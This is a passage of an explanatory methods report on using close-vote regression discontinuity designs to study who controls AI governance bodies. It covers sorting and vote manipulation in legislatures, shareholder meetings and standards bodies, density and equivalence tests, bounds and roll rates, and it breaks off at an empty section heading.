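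Researchers can't test the continuity assumption directly, but they can check whether anything fixed before the vote jumps at the cutoff. Chin and Shi (2023), in *Average and heterogeneous effects of political party on education finance and outcomes*, checked nine earlier characteristics of US states, including unemployment, income and school spending. Eight showed no significant jump, but states where Democrats had narrowly won the governorship and the lower house were 21 percentage points more likely to have a Democratic senate already. A gap this large relative to its standard error would appear by chance in at least one of nine independent checks less than 3 per cent of the time. Chin and Shi adjusted for the senate in their main estimates and pointed out that Democrats held only about 3 per cent more of the senate seats in those states. Some of the effect they attribute to the governor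 and the house could still be due to the senate.

Another worry is that someone with influence over the count could turn a narrow loss into a narrow win. But of the settings Eggers and colleagues (2013) examined, only recent US House elections had suspiciously many narrow wins for the incumbent party.

Even a sound estimate applies only to close cases. In Turkey, the Islamic party lost by 28 points on average, so the estimate from close elections is weak evidence of what an Islamic mayor would have done in a typical, firmly secular town.

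### Why one election is easier than a whole body

A mayoralty is decided by one contest, but control of a committee or chamber usually depends on several, and seats come in whole numbers. On a nine-seat body that decides by simple majority, the closest a group can get to 50 per cent of the seats is four (44.4 per cent) or five (55.6 per cent), so a researcher can't observe what happens as the share approaches the cutoff. On a seven-seat board the gap is wider, from 42.9 to 57.1 per cent.

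The seat count also doesn't show how close the result was. A group with five seats of nine may have won each by 30 points, so that luck played no part in its majority, or it may have won one of them only because a dozen voters stayed at home. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, in *Incremental Democracy*, tried using the Democrats' share of seats in US state legislatures as a running variable. They found that the states on either side of the cutoff already differed in important ways, and concluded that the share was too coarse and too easy to manipulate to use.

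### Combining the margins of several contests

Feigenbaum, Fouirnaies and Hall (2017), in *The Majority-Party Disadvantage*, proposed combining the margins of individual contests into a single score. The researcher counts how many seats would have to change hands for control to change, finds the closest contests that could have produced that change, and measures how far those contests were from going the other way. The score is negative if the group lacks control.

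On a nine-seat body, a group with four seats needs one more for a majority. If its narrowest loss was by 2 points, its score is −2. A group with five seats loses control if it loses one, so its score is its smallest winning margin. A group with six seats loses control only if it loses two. If its two narrowest wins were by 1 point and 4 points, its score is 4, because with a swing of 1 point against it everywhere, it would lose a seat but keep its majority.

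Taking the last seat to fall is the simplest measure. Feigenbaum and colleagues instead square the margins, add them and take the square root, which gives the straight-line distance to the point where every one of those contests is tied. Caughey and colleagues, who adopted this measure, give the example of a party two seats short whose closest losses were by 3 and 4 points. Its score is −5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Chin and Shi simply add the margins. The three measures agree when a single seat decides control and differ otherwise:

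| Seats held out of nine | Contests that decide control | Last seat to fall | Straight-line distance | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | lost by 3 and 4 points | −4 | −5 | −7 |
| 4 | lost by 2 points | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | won by 1 point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | won by 1 and 4 points | 4 | 4.1 | 5 |

The choice of measure can even reverse which of two bodies came closer to changing hands. Suppose a group on each body holds three seats, and the first group lost its two nearest contests by 3 and 3 points while the second lost its two by 0.5 and 4. The first group was closer by the larger of the two margins (3 against 4), but the second was closer by straight-line distance (4.0 against 4.2) and by the sum (4.5 against 6). The best measure depends on how chance affected the contests. If a single piece of news moved them all together, the larger margin is the natural measure. If separate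 chance events affected each contest, the sum comes closer to counting the votes that would have had to change.

De Magalhães objects in *Estimating slim-majority effects in US state legislatures with a regression discontinuity design* that there are infinitely many such measures and no agreed way to choose between them. The objection is fair, since a researcher could try several and report whichever gave the most interesting result. Researchers would mostly answer it if they named one measure in the registered plan and also published the results from the others.

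### Treating a one-seat majority as a lottery

De Magalhães instead keeps the seat count and doesn't try to approach the cutoff. He assumes that chance decided which party got the majority in chambers within a seat or two of a tie, and he compares the two groups' averages as if they came from an experiment. This approach is called local randomisation. In the second volume of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2024) recommend it as a natural choice when the running variable takes only a few values, but warn that it often needs stronger assumptions than the continuity approach does.

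One of those assumptions is that the size of the majority makes no difference within the chosen window. This is reasonable in a US state house, because a one-seat majority already gives a party the speaker's post, which controls the agenda and committee appointments, and a few more seats add no formal powers. The assumption is weaker for a nine-seat committee, where a group with six seats can still win if one of its members is ill or changes sides, but a group with five can't.

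To choose the window, De Magalhães compared the two sides on characteristics fixed before or at the election, such as past control, taxes and unemployment. He discarded any window in which one of them differed with a p-value below 0.15. This is stricter than the usual 0.05 because a higher threshold rules out more windows. He also required at least ten elections on each side. His data covered 41 states from 1960 to 2006. Majorities of one seat in the lower houses were too rare to use, with four elections on one side and seven on the other. Majorities of up to two seats passed, with 14 and 12 elections.

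He then added his own check of whether the seats that made the difference were themselves close. Ten house elections ended in a tie or a one-seat majority, and in all ten the majority party won at least one district by less than 5 points. Of the 20 elections within two seats, 19 had at least two such districts. In state senates, only 53 per cent of ties and one-seat majorities rested on a close district, and the earlier characteristics were out of balance in every window he tried. Senates have fewer chances of a close race because they average 39 seats, with about a third up for election at a time, against about 100 in a house.

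The standard checks designed for smooth running variables showed no problem with the senates, so a researcher who ran only those checks would have made a comparison that De Magalhães's tests reject.

His added check is easy to pass in a chamber with 100 contests, because at least one is nearly always close. It would be much harder to pass on a small body, where it is also more useful. If a group won five of nine seats and every contest was decided by at least 20 points, its majority wasn't a matter of luck, even though it was as small as possible.

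### What party control changed in US states

Until the end of the twentieth century, US states with Democratic governors had more conservative policies than states with Republican ones, which could wrongly suggest that electing Democrats made policy more conservative. Caughey and colleagues instead compared states where a Democrat narrowly won with states where one narrowly lost. They scored each state's policy liberalism in each year from 1936 to 2014, using nearly 150 policies. Narrowly electing a Democratic governor raised the score by about 0.03 in the governor's first year, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only about 0.07. The standard deviation of the score between states is about 0.9.

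The estimates for control of the lower house use the combined margins from elections between 1968 and 2012. A narrow Democratic majority raised the score by 0.05 after one year, and the gain had disappeared by the fourth. The effect grew between the early years of the period and the end, from roughly nothing to 0.08. One unit on the scale corresponds to about 14 percentage points in the share of policies on which a state takes the liberal option. An effect of 0.08 is therefore about one percentage point, or about half a policy out of the 45 yes-or-no policies in the 2010 data.

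Control of an AI body could matter more than these small effects suggest. A party that wins a state house still needs the senate and usually the governor to pass a law, whereas a majority on a company's board can decide alone. A state also carries over nearly all its laws from the year before, while a board considers each new model afresh. But a board's factions may agree more than Democrats and Republicans do, which would make the effect of control smaller. Caughey and colleagues found larger effects where the two parties' voters and legislators were further apart, which suggests that a researcher should first ask how much the rival groups on a body disagree. If the Trust's directors and the founders' directors at Anthropic want much the same thing, giving either group full control would change few decisions.

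An average can also combine effects that point in opposite directions. Chin and Shi studied 575 state elections between 1982 and 2016 and estimated how state spending changed when Democrats narrowly won both the house and the governorship. Over the next three years, states spent about $28 less per resident on schools. The estimate was $114 less after elections held in presidential years and $50 more after other elections. The $50 estimate has a standard error of about $28, so the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two estimates is too large to attribute to chance if the standard errors are right. Chin and Shi suggest that turnout or national campaigns might explain the difference, but they don't test either. Their comparison group also mixes states run entirely by Republicans with states where the parties shared power.

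Control of a body may change its decisions without changing outcomes. *Noisy Retrospection* (Dynes and Holbein, 2020) found that party control of US states had almost no effect within two to four years on 47 measures of economic, educational, health, crime and environmental outcomes. A study of an AI board should therefore probably measure the board's decisions, such as delays and conditions on release, before looking for a change in accidents or misuse.

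A majority can also use its control in ways that no final vote reveals. In McGrath and Ryan's *Party Effects in State Legislative Committees* (2019), which covers every state legislative committee between 1996 and 2014, holding the majority gave a party a bonus of 8.5 percentage points in committee seats and moved the committees' politics towards its own. McGrath and Ryan's running variable was the share of seats, which balanced badly for Caughey and colleagues. Their second comparison is more reassuring because it uses exactly tied chambers, where no party had control. It also pointed to partisan committees, and bills passed with larger coalitions in tied chambers than in chambers with a bare majority. The equivalent at Anthropic would be the board's nominating committee, whose consent the Trust needs to fill its fourth seat. A group that filled that committee could affect who sits on the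 board without outvoting anyone.

Researchers disagree about whether a majority helps a party keep control. Feigenbaum and colleagues found little short-term advantage at the next election and a pronounced disadvantage later, and they suggest that voters try to balance the parties over time. De Magalhães found no effect at the next election and no later disadvantage. However, his comparison of majorities of up to two seats rests on only 25 elections. He estimates that a majority lowers the chance of keeping the house by 11 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 39 points either way, so he can't rule out a large loss or a large gain. The approach that uses individual district results makes better use of the data, so its finding deserves somewhat more weight.

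### What changing one member did in city councils

City councils average about six members, so they are closer in size to AI boards. *Gender Composition and Group Behavior* (Brito Rebolledo, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024) studies more than 500 councils, in nearly 200 US cities, for which a woman had narrowly beaten or narrowly lost to a man. When several seats were up for election, it measures closeness by the gap in votes between the lowest-placed winner and the highest-placed loser. Its data also include more than 40,000 sets of minutes, which record who proposed each motion and how members voted.

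A narrow win by a woman raised women's share of the council by 20 percentage points and their share of motions by 25. Part of the increase in motions came from women already on the council. When a second woman joined a council that would otherwise have had one, the first woman's share of motions rose by about 15 points. The councils' spending did not clearly change, and neither did the share of motions that passed unanimously or failed.

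Brito Rebolledo and colleagues argue that decisions stayed the same because the men and women on these councils wanted similar things, and they found that both proposed motions on similar subjects. That explanation fits their evidence, but 90 per cent of motions passed unanimously and 44 per cent were purely administrative, so decisions had little room to change. The study measures the effect of replacing one member rather than the effect of control, since a second woman on a council of six is still far from a majority. It is most relevant to appointments to AI bodies, where a new trustee or director may speak up more, and encourage others to, without changing what the body decides.

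### How reliable the published studies are

Stommes and colleagues reviewed all 45 studies that relied on a regression discontinuity design in three leading political-science journals between 2009 and 2018. They looked at each main result's t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A result counts as significant at the 5 per cent level if its t-statistic exceeds about 1.96. If this threshold had no influence on what gets published, about as many results should fall just below it as just above. Within 20 per cent of the threshold, 5 fell below and 14 above.

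Researchers can produce this pattern by trying different bandwidths until a result becomes significant. But the bunching was stronger among studies that let software choose the bandwidth, so Stommes and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. They think it more likely that researchers abandon insignificant results or that journals reject them. They also reanalysed 39 estimates from 25 studies with current methods. The estimates changed little, but their standard errors grew, so many of the originals had looked more certain than they were.

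Most of the studies were also too small. Only 22 per cent of the analyses, and 13 per cent of those that used elections, had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is a respectable size in social science. When studies are small, a preference for publishing significant results tends to exaggerate the published effects. If the true effect is 1 and the standard error is also 1, an estimate has to be almost 2 to reach significance, so if only significant results are published, any positive one will be at least about twice the true effect.

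This isn't a reason to dismiss every close-vote study. A similar review in economics found much less bunching, perhaps because economists often have larger datasets. Caughey and colleagues and Chin and Shi both used intervals that correct for bias, and Caughey and colleagues' most important estimates are small, which exaggeration would not produce. Chin and Shi's larger estimates for presidential years and for other years need more caution, because each is based on about half the elections. Stommes and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate, before running a study, whether it can detect a plausible effect, and abandon it if it can't.

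### Which AI bodies could supply close votes

To use the method on an AI governance body, a researcher needs contests that a group could have lost, a published vote count that includes the losers, later decisions to compare, and enough cases near the cutoff. Each of the three bodies that most need studying fails the first or second of these requirements.

Anthropic's Trust never had to win its seats in a vote, so there is no margin to measure. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote normally settles the election of the other directors in advance. A close contest would probably require the founders to split, and it would provide only one election at one company. Outsiders don't know whether anyone has ever competed for a place on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

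No public record shows which experts narrowly missed selection for JTC 21, the European AI standards committee. Members' votes on drafts have a cutoff, but that cutoff determines whether a standard passes, not who controls the committee.

Standards groups that elect their chairs would be more promising, provided they publish vote counts. A researcher could compare groups where a company's candidate narrowly won with groups where one narrowly lost, and count the binding requirements in the resulting texts. On committees like JTC 21, where the chair has no vote, this would show the effect of running the meetings, which is a form of agenda control and weaker than control of the committee. The researcher would also need to pool many groups, since a single committee elects a chair only every few years.

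The best data probably come from public bodies that decide about AI among other things. State legislators vote on AI bills, and their elections and votes are on record. But close majorities are rare. De Magalhães had 26 usable house elections out of fewer than 1,000, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, the elections from 2018 to 2024, which number at most 196, would have produced about five usable ones. City councils are far more numerous, and they decide matters such as whether the police may buy facial-recognition software, but collecting the data would be slow. Brito Rebolledo and colleagues sent records requests to more than 2,500 cities to get usable election results from nearly 200, and then spent two years downloading minutes by hand.

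## How people act in anticipation of a threshold

Close votes give a fair comparison only if nobody could arrange which side of the cutoff each case fell on. Members of governing bodies usually know the cutoff, care about the result and have time to act before the vote. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, compares the problem to a medical trial. A doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a heart drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients find out, they will move to room A, and the two groups will no longer be alike. The doctor could notice because room A would be unusually full. Researchers call it sorting when people deliberately place cases on the preferred side of a cutoff.

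Trying to influence a vote doesn't by itself spoil the comparison. A group that campaigns hard improves its chances, but if luck still decides the last few votes, it will end up just below the cutoff about as often as just above it. The comparison is spoiled when someone can control the result almost exactly, which is hard with 100,000 voters but easy with seven directors, because the chair can phone the other six and find out how they will vote.

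### What people do before a vote

Suppose a group of companies proposes looser testing rules to many standards committees, each of which decides by simple majority. A researcher scores how loose each published standard is, then compares committees where the proposal narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed.

The companies will probably start by counting the votes they expect. The count causes no bias by itself, but they need it to do anything else precisely. If they expect a narrow defeat, they can withdraw the proposal, which removes a narrow failure from the data. The direction of the bias then depends on which proposals they withdraw. If they withdraw proposals in return for concessions from the committee, the remaining failures come from the least accommodating committees, which write the strictest standards, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of passing. If they withdraw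 proposals made to the most hostile committees to avoid a public defeat, the comparison understates the effect.

A proposal's supporters can also soften its text until the last doubtful member accepts it. Many proposals that pass narrowly will then be weakened versions, and a researcher who treats them as the originals will underestimate the effect the originals would have had.

Delaying the vote until an opponent leaves usually biases the estimate upwards. Companies wait longest for the rules they care about most, and they probably press for those rules in other ways, and that pressure would have loosened the standard even if the vote had failed. Recruiting new voters has the same effect, because the richest and most determined groups do most of the recruiting.

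Delay can ruin the comparison even if the companies can't be sure of winning the second vote. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) gives the example of an exam that only failing students may retake. Students can't choose their marks, but some who fail will pass on the second attempt, so those left just below the pass mark are mostly students who didn't retake it. A chair who reopens a question only after losing creates the same imbalance among committees.

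A group may also stop just short of a majority on purpose, because crossing 50 per cent can bring disclosure duties, independence rules or bad publicity. A company with 49 per cent of a committee's votes and one reliable ally nearly always gets its way, but a researcher using the 50 per cent cutoff would record it as lacking control. Committees on either side of the cutoff then behave much alike, so the estimated effect of control shrinks towards zero.

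### Counting cases on each side

McCrary turned the crowded waiting room into a statistical test, which researchers now call the density test. The density is the share of cases per unit of the running variable, such as per percentage point of the vote. The test measures how abruptly the density changes at the cutoff:

log jump = ln(density just above the cutoff) − ln(density just below it)

A log jump of 0 means cases are equally common on both sides, and 0.69 means they are twice as common just above. To estimate it, the researcher draws a histogram with very narrow bars, making sure that no bar straddles the cutoff. They then fit a weighted line on each side, as when estimating an effect, with the heights of the bars as the outcome. The standard error is approximately

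√[(24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ÷ (n × h)]

where f₊ and f₋ are the two densities at the cutoff, and n and h are again the number of cases and the bandwidth.

McCrary tried the test in two settings. Voters in a large secret ballot can hardly coordinate to produce an exact result, and in 16,917 contested elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, the jump in the log density of the Democratic margin at zero was −0.060, with a standard error of 0.108. House members can coordinate their own votes, because they vote in public and deal with each other for years, and party leaders tend to bring up bills that they expect to pass narrowly. In 35,052 House roll calls between 1857 and 2004, the jump in log density at 50 per cent was 0.521, with a standard error of 0.079. Roll calls were about 1.7 times as dense just above 50 per cent as just below it. Bills passed by one or two votes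 2.6 times as often as they failed by that margin.

Matter and Slotwinski (2016), in *Precise Control over Legislative Vote Outcomes*, examined 12,404 House votes from 1990 to 2014 with a related method. The density of outcomes was 1.85 times as high just above 50 per cent support as just below it. The ratio was about 3 in election years but only 1.2 in other years, and the 1.2 could easily be due to chance. Some legislators privately tell their leaders that they will vote yes only if needed, which would produce this pattern. Matter and Slotwinski suspect that money also plays a part. Campaign donations to House members averaged about $194,000 a day more in the four weeks before and after narrow passes than around narrow defeats.

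Matter and Slotwinski estimated that about 357 more votes landed just above the threshold than would have otherwise. Their estimate depends on an eleventh-order polynomial, and such high-order curves often fit badly near a cutoff. Party discipline may also explain part of the jump. If a party with 221 of the 435 seats always votes together, it wins every contested vote with 50.8 per cent, without anyone manipulating the result. Matter and Slotwinski set this explanation aside because no rule binds House members to their party, but members can vote together without one. On an AI body with a dominant bloc, a cluster of cases just above 50 per cent might likewise reflect only the bloc's control.

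### How managers win close shareholder votes

Shareholder votes show stronger sorting than the House does. Listokin (2007), *Management Always Wins the Close Ones*, studied nearly 13,000 votes on US managers' proposals to their shareholders between 1997 and 2004. Managers won 33 votes by less than one percentage point and lost 5 by less than one point. Among proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes cast, they won 100 by up to three points and lost 15 by up to three. If each of those votes were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a billion tries.

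Managers can do this because the vote counter works for them and tells them the running total, which their opponents usually can't see. If they are behind, they can call more shareholders or adjourn the meeting. In a case that Listokin describes, managers at Peerless Systems adjourned a vote on issuing new stock when they were about to lose it, contacted shareholders likely to support them, and then won. A Delaware court held that the adjournment breached their duty to shareholders unless they had a compelling justification.

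Listokin found no such jump for proposals that shareholders themselves put forward, most of which were only advisory. After the Enron scandal, companies started carrying out many more of the advisory proposals that won a majority, so managers had more reason to defeat them. Bach and Metzger (2016), in *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?*, found that from 2003 to 2016 about 75 per cent more of these proposals failed by under a point than passed by under a point. Managers can't withdraw a shareholder's proposal, so withdrawals don't explain the gap. Among other things, managers exercised their stock options, which gave them extra votes, more often when they expected a contested proposal. Bach and Metzger estimate that 11 per cent of the proposals that failed by less than ten points would have passed if managers had been unable to affect the result. In the published version, *How Close Are Close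 Shareholder Votes?* (2019), they report similar patterns in votes on executive pay and in director elections, and conclude that researchers can't routinely use close shareholder votes for regression discontinuity studies.

Managers can withdraw their own proposals, so a jump at the threshold in votes on those proposals might mean either that managers changed the results or that they withdrew proposals that were going to lose. Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022), in *Management (of) Proposals*, separated these explanations by comparing the actual results of 26,981 proposals with the smooth distribution they would have expected. If managers only withdrew losing proposals, there would be a gap below the threshold but no surplus above it. Within five points of the threshold, they found a surplus of 13.8 per cent of proposals above it and a shortfall of 20.7 per cent below. They attribute most of the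 difference between these figures to withdrawals, and estimate that managers changed the result of about 65 per cent of the proposals that were heading for a very narrow defeat.

Managers seem to have won some close votes by adjourning meetings. The jump was about twice as large at meetings where managers also asked shareholders to approve an adjournment. At Jarden Corporation's annual meeting in May 2009, for example, managers postponed the vote on a new stock compensation plan for a week, and the plan then passed by less than 0.3 per cent.

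*Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) examines when this sorting is worst, using 19,741 management proposals from 2003 to 2015. At an average company, vote results were about 2.4 times as dense just above 50 per cent as just below. The paper models the log of this ratio as a weighted sum of characteristics of the proposal and the company, so that one characteristic can be varied while the rest are held fixed. When Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the main firm that advises shareholders how to vote, opposed the managers, the estimated ratio averaged 5.6, against 2.2 when ISS supported them. The ratio was lower at companies that many stock analysts follow. It could exceed 20 for proposals that ISS opposed at large companies with few analysts.

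The analyst result held in every window around the cutoff that Tokdar and colleagues tried. The ISS result is less certain. When they split the proposals by ISS's recommendation, the ratios were almost equal (2.36 and 2.32), and they found no clear ISS effect with their model in the narrowest window. But Babenko and colleagues found a larger jump at meetings where ISS opposed a proposal, so the direction of the effect is probably right, though its size is doubtful. The link with company size is even less certain, because it was clear in only one of the four windows.

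Managers had more reason to sort around the threshold when they faced opposition, and found it easier when few outsiders were watching. If AI governance bodies are similar, close votes will be least reliable as evidence on the disputed decisions that researchers most want to study.

### Engineering a slim majority

Jeong and Shenoy found that US parties can engineer slim majorities in state legislatures when the stakes are high enough, even though a party can't see the running total in an election and has to win many separate contests (*When Control of Redistricting is at Stake*, JOP Blog). In most states, the legislature redraws congressional districts every ten years, so one election each decade decides which party draws the map. In those elections, between the 1970 and 2010 cycles, the party in power was four times as likely to barely keep the lower house as to barely lose it. In other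 elections, the two results were about equally likely.

Ordinary campaigning couldn't produce that gap. Suppose a party has a 90 per cent chance of winning each of its 55 best seats in a 99-seat house and no chance of winning the others. It wins exactly 50 seats, a bare majority, 18 per cent of the time, and exactly 49 seats 16.5 per cent of the time. For 50 to be much more common than 49, the party must be almost certain to win each seat it needs. Jeong and Shenoy found that parties spent more in these elections, concentrated the money on key races and discouraged sitting members from retiring.

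This finding complicates estimates of the effect of party control that treat a one-seat or two-seat majority as a matter of luck. If the ruling party engineered some of its slim majorities, the states just above the cutoff include more places where it was already strong, and the comparison partly measures that earlier strength. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the elections that decide redistricting and seeing whether the estimate changes. The data behind the fourfold gap are limited, because there were fewer than 250 such elections in the five cycles and only a fraction of them were close.

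### Recruiting voters in standards bodies

Standards organisations often let new members vote soon after joining, which makes it easy to recruit people for a particular vote. The US Supreme Court described an example in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association's members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees whose work had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote.

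The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all of the steel makers' 230 recruits voted against it, the other members had supported it by 390 to 164, or about 70 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the final count would have classed the vote as a near tie. The association found that the steel makers had got round its rules without breaking them. A jury awarded Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, $3.8 million in lost profits before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

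A larger case began in 2007, when national standards bodies voted on whether Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for documents, should become an international standard. For the draft to be approved, at least two thirds of the countries that participated fully in the responsible committee had to vote yes, and at most a quarter of all votes cast could be against. ISO announced in September 2007 that the draft had failed both tests. Of the 32 participating countries that cast a vote, 17 voted yes (53 per cent), five short of the 22 needed. Across all members, 18 of the 69 votes were against (26 per cent), one more than the test allowed.

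Several countries upgraded to full participation shortly before the deadline, which made their votes count towards the two-thirds test, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than twenty companies joined the national committee at the last minute, many of them Microsoft partners. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting yes, and called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled its yes vote after finding that one company had voted more than once.

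After the failed vote, delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to revise the text, and countries then had a month to change their votes. In the final count, 24 of 32 participating countries voted yes (75 per cent) and 10 of 71 votes were no (14 per cent). The sponsors had combined recruitment, a softer text and a chance for countries to change their votes after a loss, and the final margins were comfortable. A researcher who collected only close final votes would have left out this case, even though the threshold affected almost every step.

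Opponents campaigned too, and Microsoft accused IBM of leading them. When both sides recruit, their efforts can leave the numbers of narrow wins and losses unchanged but still change which countries fall on each side of the threshold.

### Sorting that the test misses

The density test works best when everyone who manipulates scores moves them in the same direction. McCrary's example of how it can fail is a summer school that helps half the pupils and harms the other half. Teachers lower the marks of some pupils who narrowly passed but would benefit, so that they can attend, and raise the marks of others who narrowly failed but would be harmed, so that they can stay away. If the two groups are equal in number, the density of marks doesn't jump at the pass mark, yet the pupils on either side differ completely and the school appears to help everyone. The density can also jump when the comparison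 is fair, as it would if teachers gave a few extra marks to some failing pupils chosen by lot.

Small samples are a more common problem. Suppose 20 proposals on AI safety rules would have narrowly passed and 20 would have narrowly failed, but sponsors withdrew half of the 20 losers before the vote. The researcher sees 20 cases just above the cutoff and 10 just below. If each case were equally likely to land on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10 per cent of the time (two-sided binomial test), so the researcher would find no significant evidence of sorting at the usual 5 per cent level.

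The researcher's result was not unusual. In samples of 30 from a body where cases are twice as common above the cutoff, this test gives a significant result only about 43 per cent of the time. McCrary's version needs more data because it also has to estimate the slope on each side. By his formula, it needs roughly 120 cases just below the cutoff and 240 just above, all within the bandwidth, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a twofold jump. Few AI bodies will hold hundreds of close votes in the foreseeable future.

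Newer tests relax some of McCrary's assumptions. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) proposes a test based on the gaps between neighbouring cases, which are shorter where cases are more crowded. The researcher chooses only one setting, and the test assumes less about the shape of the density. But votes and seats on small bodies come in whole numbers. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) points out that continuity is often a poor assumption for the running variable, and describes tests that count the cases on each side of the cutoff. These tests suit small bodies better, but they can't make up for a shortage of cases.

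### Equivalence tests and worst-case bounds

Researchers usually treat a lack of evidence for sorting as evidence that nobody sorted. *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2024) proposes reversing the burden of proof with an equivalence test. The researcher first decides how large a jump in density at the threshold would be harmless, for example a density up to 1.5 times as high on one side as on the other. They then assume that the true jump is larger, and drop that assumption only if the data rule it out. In this example, they would check that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two densities lies between 1/1.5 and 1.5.

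With 20 cases above the cutoff and 10 below, the estimated ratio is 2. A simple interval, using √(1/20 + 1/10) as the standard error of the log ratio, runs from about 1.1 to 3.8. The equivalence test therefore fails, as it should. Even if the two sides were exactly equal, passing would require at least 33 cases on each.

Fitzgerald applied his version to 45 running variables from 36 published studies. For more than 44 per cent of them, the test could not rule out an upward jump of 50 per cent. The failure rate fell below 5 per cent only if a jump of 350 per cent was treated as negligible. He concludes that meaningful sorting is still widespread in published research, but a test can also fail because the study was small. His estimate that the average jump was about 26 per cent is better support for his conclusion. He advises researchers to ask independent experts in advance how large a jump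 they would consider negligible, since anyone who sets the limit after seeing the data can choose one that the study passes.

*Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs* (Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe, 2020) shows that when people have sorted around a threshold, the data can't identify the exact effect but still limit it to a range. A researcher who knows or suspects sorting can use the jump in density at the threshold to estimate how many cases are out of place, then calculate the range by making worst-case assumptions about those cases.

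In the earlier example of 20 narrow passes and 10 narrow failures, the outcome might be whether the company later delayed a model. If companies did so in 12 of the 20 cases where the safety rule passed and 3 of the 10 where it failed, the plain estimate of the effect is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. But if sponsors also withdrew 10 losing proposals, the researcher doesn't know whether those 10 companies later delayed a model. If none did, the true rate below the cutoff was 3 out of 20, or 15 per cent. If all did, it was 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. The effect therefore lies between −5 and +45 points, so the researcher can't be sure that it is positive.

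The range changes if the surplus comes from fixed votes instead of withdrawals. If 10 of the 20 narrow passes succeeded only because somebody recruited voters, the other 10 could include 2 to 10 delays, and the range would be −10 to +70 points. If only 5 of the 20 were fixed, the other 15 would include 7 to 12 delays. The range would then be about +17 to +50 points, so the effect would be clearly positive.

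These bounds require an upper limit on the number of cases that people moved or removed. Ishihara and Sawada's method covers people who act on the expected result as well as people who fix it. They show that researchers can get that limit from the density if all the precise sorting goes in one direction. This is plausible when only managers see the running total, but much less so when two groups of companies are both recruiting. Researchers can sometimes narrow the bounds by finding out what happened to the withdrawn proposals, so it is worth collecting agendas and early drafts as well as votes.

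### Agenda control and roll rates

All these methods start from votes that a body held or was about to hold, but a group with agenda control can settle matters before then. Suppose that ten draft rules are ready, five strict and five lenient, and that most members of a committee would rather have any of them than no rule. A cautious chair would bring the five strict drafts to a vote, a chair from a large AI company would bring the five lenient ones, and the committee would adopt all five in either case. The record would be the same under both chairs, with five votes, five approvals, no close contests and no jump at the cutoff, but the standard would be far stricter under the cautious chair.

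A threshold can also affect decisions by making a vote unnecessary. In *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment*, Cuñat, Lü and Wu study laws that made shareholder votes binding when they concerned majority voting, the rule that directors need a majority of votes to be elected. They report that managers responded by introducing majority voting themselves, which crowded out shareholders' proposals, and tended to adopt versions that left managers more control. A researcher who counted successful shareholder proposals might have concluded that shareholders had lost influence, even though they had gained power and changed the companies' rules.

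Political scientists use roll rates to detect some agenda control from votes. A group is rolled when a proposal passes although most of the group voted against it:

roll rate = proposals that passed against the group's majority ÷ all proposals put to a final vote

A group that controls the agenda won't schedule proposals that it opposes but expects to pass, so it should rarely be rolled, or outvoted on a proposal that passes. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins found that the majority party in the US House was almost never rolled on the final passage of bills, while the minority party was rolled often. They took this as evidence that the majority party keeps unwelcome bills off the floor.

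Keith Krehbiel objected, in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007), that the minority would be rolled (outvoted on a change most of its members oppose) more often even if parties had no power. On a seven-member board, for example, the members might sit at 1 to 7 on a scale of strictness, with a lenient group at 1, 2 and 3 and a strict group at 4, 5, 6 and 7. Nobody controls the agenda, so on every matter the board votes on replacing the existing rule with the middle member's preferred rule, 4, and the replacement always wins. If the existing rule is at 2, members 1 and 2 vote to keep it and the lenient group is rolled. If it is at 5, members 5, 6 and 7 vote to keep it and the strict group is rolled. When the existing rules are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the lenient group is rolled on half the matters and the strict group on a quarter.

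If the strict group chooses what reaches a vote, it keeps off the agenda the quarter of matters on which it would have been rolled, so its roll rate falls to zero. The lenient group's rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because it loses four out of every six votes instead of four out of eight. Since the lenient group is rolled more often under both arrangements, a gap between the two groups is weak evidence of agenda control. A sharp fall in a group's own roll rate when it gains the chair is better evidence, provided its members' views and the matters awaiting a decision stay about the same.

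Roll rates can still miss proposals that a cautious chair drops because of an unrecorded threat, and they mean little on a body that settles nearly everything by consensus. Calculating them also requires knowing how each member voted, which neither company boards nor JTC 21 make public. The national standards bodies see JTC 21's voting reports, so any of them could work out which countries are outvoted most often and whether that changes with the chair.

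## Other reasons threshold comparisons fail

A threshold study can give a wrong answer, or no answer, even if nobody has tried to influence which side of the cutoff the cases fall on. The most common problem is having too few cases.

### Too few cases

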